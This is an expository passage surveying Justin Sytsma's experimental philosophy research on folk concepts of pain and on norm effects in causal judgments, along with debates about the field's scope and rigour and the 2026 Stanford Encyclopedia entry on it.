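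Defenders of the bodily view could reply that people may have heard "Zed has pain" as "Zed is hurting". Salomons and colleagues guarded against this in Maya's case by first asking whether she was aware of any pain, but they didn't do so for the twins. Defenders could also say that not every injury has the quality of pain, and that Maya's didn't. Neither reply helps with brain stimulation, where there is no bodily disturbance for a pain to belong to.

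The standard view has the opposite difficulty. It fits Maya, Zed and the surgeon's patient, but it can't explain why most people say that Sally's hand and Greg's leg were in pain. One difference is that a drug, a film or the heat of battle could be keeping Sally, Greg and the distracted patient from feeling something, while nothing similar affects Maya or Zed. People may believe in unfelt pains mainly when they can see what is blocking the feeling. Nobody in this exchange tested that directly.

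### One word, two meanings?

Several critics conclude that ordinary thinking about pain is mixed. In *Is the folk concept of pain polyeidic?*, Borg, Harrison and colleagues (2020) propose that people have one concept of pain with several strands, some bodily and some mental, and that the situation affects which strand matters most. Michelle Liu (2023) instead attributes the variation to language. According to *The Polysemy View of Pain*, words such as "ache" and "hurt" have two related senses, one for a bodily state and one for a mental state, and each sense expresses its own concept. "Book" works similarly, since a book can be heavy as an object and funny as a text.

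Both proposals can accommodate all the survey results, unlike the bodily and standard views. But they yield few predictions unless their proponents specify in advance which strand or sense a given story will bring out. Salomons and colleagues suggest one way to tell the two proposals apart. If some people give more mental answers than others across many different stories, the variation probably lies in how they think about pain and not just in the word. Sytsma has moved some way towards the critics, saying in a footnote to the textbook chapter that people sometimes treat pains as mental states too, and that researchers still disagree about how much.

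Liu had also challenged the bodily view on grammatical grounds. English speakers say "I have a pain in my back" much as they say "I have a coin in my pocket", which makes a pain sound like an object with a location. In 2020 Liu and Colin Klein claimed that Mandarin has no such form and that this threatened the bodily view. In *Can a Bodily Theorist of Pain Speak Mandarin?* (2021), Nie defended the view by searching a large Chinese corpus. The results included phrases that Nie translates as "pain in belly" and "one pain after another", and others meaning that there is a pain in some part of the body. Some of the results were not real examples, but enough were to refute the claim that Mandarin lacks the form.

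Nie also argues that the form would prove little either way. If a pain is in my fingertip and my fingertip is in my mouth, it sounds odd to conclude that the pain is in my mouth. Many philosophers infer that "in" doesn't have its usual spatial sense when people talk about pain, but Reuter, Michael Sienhold and Sytsma argue that the conclusion about the mouth follows.

### From the folk conception to pain itself

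Reuter and Sytsma accept that common sense may be wrong about pain. Their results bear on what pain is only because philosophers had used common sense as their main evidence for the standard view. If most people allow unfelt pains, philosophers lose that evidence, but the view could still be true. The critics' results make it just as hard for a bodily theorist to use common sense as evidence.

Another argument for the standard view doesn't depend on what most people say. Joseph Levine holds that when we attend to the quality of a toothache, it doesn't seem like something that could exist in a tooth without anyone being aware of it. Reuter and Sytsma reply that if experience made this evident, the ordinary conception of pain would reflect it. Sytsma reasoned the same way about phenomenal consciousness. Both arguments have a gap, because people can miss what careful attention would reveal.

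The bodily view also has a hard case, phantom limb pain. An amputee can feel severe pain in a foot that no longer exists. If pains are qualities of body parts, the amputee is hallucinating a pain in the missing foot. Researchers could survey people to find out how many would accept this, but a bodily theorist would still have to explain why something that hurts so much is not a pain.

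## Causation, responsibility and the case for experimental philosophy

Jonathan Livengood, Sytsma's fellow student at Pittsburgh and now a philosopher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, worked on causation before Sytsma did. In 2007 he and Machery published experiments on whether people count absences, such as a failure to act, as causes. By 2010 Livengood and Sytsma had published a joint paper on philosophical training and reflective thinking. Soon afterwards they and David Rose, then at Rutgers University, turned to causal attributions ("X caused Y").

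Most philosophers treat "caused" as a purely descriptive word. On this view, whether an action broke a rule has no bearing on whether it caused anything. Many also expect a good theory of causation to agree with what ordinary speakers say about particular cases, so it matters to them whether ordinary speakers use the word purely descriptively.

### Two wires and a battery

In 2009 Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe described a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire both touch its battery at once. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay in another part of the machine. One day both wires touch the battery and the machine short-circuits. Each participant read a statement naming one of the wires as the cause and rated it from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average rating was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black wire,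 according to a 2026 encyclopedia entry by Sytsma and colleagues.

Physically, the two wires contributed equally, since the machine would have been fine if either one had not made contact. The only difference was that the red wire was in the wrong place. Judging the two wires differently is a norm effect, which means that people's answers to a seemingly factual question depend on whether someone or something broke a norm.

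Hitchcock and Knobe explain the effect by how people imagine alternatives. When something breaks a norm, people readily imagine what would have happened if it hadn't. They picture the red wire staying in its proper place, see that this would have prevented the short circuit, and conclude that the red wire caused it. The same reasoning would work for the black wire, but few people think of it because the black wire was working as it should.

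Mark Alicke, a psychologist, thinks that the desire to blame biases people's judgments about causes. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann suspect that participants misread the question as one about who is accountable. On all of these explanations, the word "cause" is purely descriptive. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose proposed instead that when people say someone caused an outcome, they usually mean roughly that the person is responsible for it. On this responsibility account, people who give the rule-breaker a higher rating are using the word correctly.

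The example of the wires seems to support Hitchcock and Knobe, because a wire can't be guilty of anything. Sytsma responded in a 2022 article on blaming artifacts for bad outcomes, arguing that responsibility in the ordinary sense involves norms, but not necessarily moral ones. If he is right, people can hold a misplaced wire responsible for a breakdown without thinking it did anything immoral.

### Who took the pens?

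Knobe and Ben Fraser had already found a norm effect in 2008 with a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens but professors are not, though both usually do. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs one. People were far more likely to say that Professor Smith caused the problem than that the assistant did. By 2009 several researchers, including Hitchcock and Knobe, had concluded that people pick out whatever is abnormal as the cause, whether it breaks a rule or is merely unusual.

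In *Two types of typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) pointed out that behaviour can be unusual for a group or for a particular person. Smoking during a seminar break may be rare among professors but routine for one who smokes. They predicted that the group's habits would make no difference to people's judgments about causes, since "everybody was doing it" is a poor excuse. They predicted that a person's own habits would matter, but in the opposite direction to what other researchers expected. A habitual jaywalker seems more to blame for an accident than someone who rarely jaywalks, so people would be more willing to call the habitual jaywalker its cause.

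They tested this in six online studies with 1,675 native English speakers who had little or no training in philosophy. The studies used different versions of the pen story, only some of which specified who had permission to take pens. Participants were more likely to say that a character caused the problem if he regularly took pens, but what other people usually did had no significant effect. An assistant who regularly took pens with permission got a higher causal rating than Professor Smith did when he broke the rule in a way that was unusual for him.

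That last result goes further than the jaywalking example suggests, because the assistant was doing nothing wrong. But participants might have assumed that a habitual pen-taker had taken several more pens by the time the receptionist ran out. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose saw this problem and removed the delay from the story, and the effect of habit remained.

These findings count against the idea that people look for whatever is abnormal. They don't distinguish the responsibility account from Alicke's or from Samland and Waldmann's, because people also have more reason to blame a habitual offender, and participants would judge him more harshly if they thought the question was about accountability. The 2012 predictions also depended on the three authors' own judgments about responsibility. Several later studies found that people rate "caused" and "is responsible for" in much the same way.

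### What people say was "caused"

If participants misread the question, the norm effect should be weaker in text that wasn't written to answer one. In *Causal Attributions and Corpus Analysis* (2019), Sytsma, Bluhm and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in the Corpus of Contemporary American English. The nouns that most often followed "caused the" were "death", "accident", "crash" and "problem". Of the 50 most common, independent raters classed 30 as negative, 19 as neutral and only one as positive.

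People may simply talk more about bad events, so the researchers compared eight near-synonyms. Of the 20 nouns that most often followed each phrase, 16 were negative for "caused the", three for "created the" and one for "produced the". Only "precipitated the", with 13, did not differ significantly from "caused the".

They then compared "caused the" with "responsible for the". The table gives the number of times that some common nouns followed each phrase.

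| Noun | "responsible for the" | "caused the" |
|---|---|---|
| death | 130 | 103 |
| damage | 24 | 24 |
| destruction | 18 | 16 |
| attack | 46 | 3 |
| murder | 44 | 2 |
| problem | 13 | 79 |
| accident | 11 | 87 |

The first three rows fit the responsibility account well, but the other four do not. Sytsma and colleagues explain the figures for "attack" and "murder" by noting that English has shorter ways to say that someone caused these, such as "she attacked". For "problem" and "accident", they point out that speakers often ask what caused something without assuming that a person caused it. In the corpus, "what caused" was nearly five times as common as "who caused" (1,189 to 250), whereas "who is responsible for" far outnumbered "what is responsible for" (412 to 16). "Caused" and "responsible for" are therefore not interchangeable in general, though they may be close to it when the cause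 is a person, the case the 2012 article was about.

The study also used a model that places words with similar uses, such as "physician" and "doctor", close together. In non-academic English, "caused the" had a similarity of 0.63 with "responsible for the" and 0.55 with "blame". In a corpus built from two online philosophy encyclopedias, its similarity with "blame" was only 0.16, so philosophers seem to use "caused" differently from other people. Since no researcher prompted this language, the corpus results are hard to reconcile with the idea that norm effects come from misread questions. They are less of a problem for Alicke's account, as the researchers admit in a footnote, because a desire to blame could affect everyday speech as well as survey answers.

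### Can someone cause harm without being responsible for it?

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they caused it, but that they can cause it without being responsible. In 2023 Sytsma, Willemsen and Reuter checked whether ordinary speakers agree, using a test that separates what a sentence means from what it suggests. "I tried to publish a book" suggests that the speaker failed, but the speaker can add that they don't mean that. Nobody can sensibly call Tom a bachelor and add that they don't mean he is unmarried, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

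In the first study, 71 people rated whether a speaker named Sally contradicted herself, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). The average rating was 6.57 when Sally said that someone caused a bad outcome but denied meaning that he was responsible for it, and 6.85 when she said that he was responsible but denied meaning that he caused it. The difference was not significant. For comparison, the average was 7.29 for calling something a lake while denying that it consists of water, and 1.84 for saying that someone caused an outcome while denying that he wanted it.

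Philosophers sometimes use "responsible" in a purely causal sense, and the result would be trivial if participants read it that way. The researchers therefore replaced it with "to blame" and then with "at fault" in two further studies, and participants still saw a contradiction. This is probably the best evidence that the norm is part of what "caused" means. Participants read a single sentence with no story about a rule-breaker, so there was less to prompt a desire to blame. But all the outcomes were bad (a deleted file, a broken window and a patient getting worse), so some of that desire may have remained.

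The results were less clear when the researchers put the sentences in context. In one story, John deletes a file because he never got the email about a new policy against it. People still tended to find it contradictory to say that he caused the deletion but was not responsible, with an average rating of 6.18. The average for another sentence of this kind was 4.16, below the midpoint. When someone has a suitable excuse, "caused" can apparently be used without implying responsibility, at least in some sentences.

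### Do alternatives come first?

In 2015, Jonathan Phillips, Jamie Luguri and Knobe reported evidence for Hitchcock and Knobe's account. They used a story with no moral information and asked some participants to describe what the character could have done differently. This changed people's causal judgments in much the same way as making the character's action immoral. Thinking about alternatives seemed to be enough to produce the effect.

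In *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions*, Sytsma (2023) suggested another explanation. Writing down what someone could have done differently may lead people to think that the person should have done it, and this may change their causal judgments. Sytsma tested the two explanations with the same method, and the results supported the one based on moral evaluation. The paper, published as a book chapter in 2024, weakens one of the main arguments for the alternatives account, and its findings are also compatible with Alicke's view.

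Alicke and Sytsma disagree about whether people make a mistake when they let norms affect their causal judgments. Survey ratings alone can hardly settle this, because both expect the ratings to follow blame. *Poisoned Babies, Shot Fathers, and Ruined Experiments* points out that philosophers who want theories of causation to match ordinary judgments cannot also say that people simply confuse causation with responsibility, though many would like to.

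The same paper offers evidence against a bolder claim that Livengood and Sytsma made in 2020. Suppose a killer poisons a bottle and an unsuspecting nurse gives it to a baby. Most theories of causation imply that if the killer caused the baby's death by way of the nurse's action, the nurse's action caused it too. Livengood and Sytsma predicted that ordinary people would reject this when the intermediary shares none of the responsibility, and reported studies that supported their prediction. A researcher who ran a new test called the 2020 conclusion "a bit hasty" on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, reporting that people's answers depended on the wording and on which other questions appeared alongside.

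### What counts as experimental philosophy

Livengood and Sytsma explain the thinking behind this kind of work in their 2015 textbook, *The Theory and Practice of Experimental Philosophy*. Sytsma told the Blog of the APA that it was the first book to defend a broad conception of the field, on which experimental philosophers can collect data on anything that bears on a philosophical question. The narrow conception limits them to studying intuitions, usually people's judgments about imagined cases.

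The narrow conception is attractive because it gives the field its own method and subject, and because it describes most of the famous early studies. Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, two leading experimental philosophers, wrote in 2007 that the whole movement shared the aim of studying intuitions with the methods of psychology.

Livengood and Sytsma reply that this leaves out work that nearly everyone counts as experimental philosophy. For example, Eric Schwitzgebel wanted to know whether studying ethics makes people behave better, as Aristotle seems to have assumed. He examined the records of 32 academic libraries rather than anyone's intuitions, and found that ethics books were more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. Livengood and Sytsma also surveyed experimental philosophers, who disagreed among themselves but tended to deny that the field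 covers only intuitions.

Sytsma's main reason is the more general one that philosophers make many claims about the world, only some of which concern intuitions, and all of them need evidence. The textbook therefore tells readers to begin with a philosophical argument, find a testable premise, and only then design a study. It also connects the field with Boyle and Newton, who called their work experimental philosophy.

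A broad definition makes experimental philosophy harder to distinguish from social science, but it also lets defenders answer most objections by saying that the objection applies to only part of the field. Most of Sytsma's research would still count under a narrower definition, since his studies of consciousness, pain and causation nearly all concern ordinary judgments or ordinary words.

### Is it philosophy, and is it any good?

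One objection that would apply to the field even on the broad conception is that the work isn't philosophy. Tom Sorell argued in 2018 that experimental philosophers borrow their techniques from psychology and other social sciences, so their work may belong there. Livengood and Sytsma answered that shared questions hold a discipline together. Biologists use very different methods but all study living things, and experimental philosophers likewise study the same questions as other philosophers.

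This reply doesn't draw a clear boundary either, because Alicke, Samland and Waldmann are psychologists who ask much the same question about "cause" as Sytsma and Livengood. A simpler reply is that it doesn't matter which department the work belongs to if it helps to answer the question.

A stricter version of the objection is that philosophers should not use scientific findings at all. Few philosophers now seem to hold this view. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 60% of 1,733 philosophers favoured empirical philosophy when asked which methods were the most useful or important. This shows support for using scientific results, but not necessarily for philosophers running their own experiments.

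The other objection is that philosophers do experiments badly. Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, called the field "imitation psychology" in 2010. Its defenders reply that critics tend to focus on a few early studies, that psychologists are often co-authors, and that experimental philosophers publish regularly in psychology journals. Researchers have also checked the field for errors in statistical reporting, for signs that authors had tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, and for results that fail to replicate. According to Sytsma and colleagues, the field did better on all three than the critics' remarks suggest.

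Williamson had a point about some of the early work, and the 2026 entry concedes that some of it fell short of present standards. Sytsma's research illustrates how standards have risen. The 2010 study of unfelt pain was small, whereas the researchers registered their predictions in advance for the three main studies of "caused" and "responsible" in 2023. Sytsma and Buckwalter also gave Williamson a chapter in their 2016 *Companion to Experimental Philosophy* to make the philosophical case against the field.

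### The 2026 encyclopedia entry

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a standard reference work, so its entry on experimental philosophy will be many readers' introduction to the field. In April 2026, a new entry by Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen replaced an earlier one by another author. They adopt the broad conception from the start and present the study of intuitions as one prominent part of the field.

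The field's best-known dispute is over whether philosophers should rely on untested judgments about philosophical cases. Some experimental philosophers say they shouldn't, because they have found that these judgments vary with culture or with the way a case is presented. Critics reply, for instance, that trained philosophers judge cases better than other people do. Sytsma and colleagues cover this argument at length but say that only a minority of the field's work concerns it. They suggest that most of the research is meant to explain why people make the judgments they do.

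All three authors have a stake in some of the debates they survey. Together they wrote the 2019 corpus study, with Roland Bluhm, and the 2023 study of "caused" and "responsible", and the entry includes the responsibility account among the explanations of norm effects. They describe and cite rival accounts, but briefly. Their treatment of pain is more one-sided. They use Reuter and Sytsma's soldier study as a model of how a simple survey can cast doubt on a philosophical assumption, and refer readers to Borg, Salomons and their colleagues for criticism without saying what those critics found.
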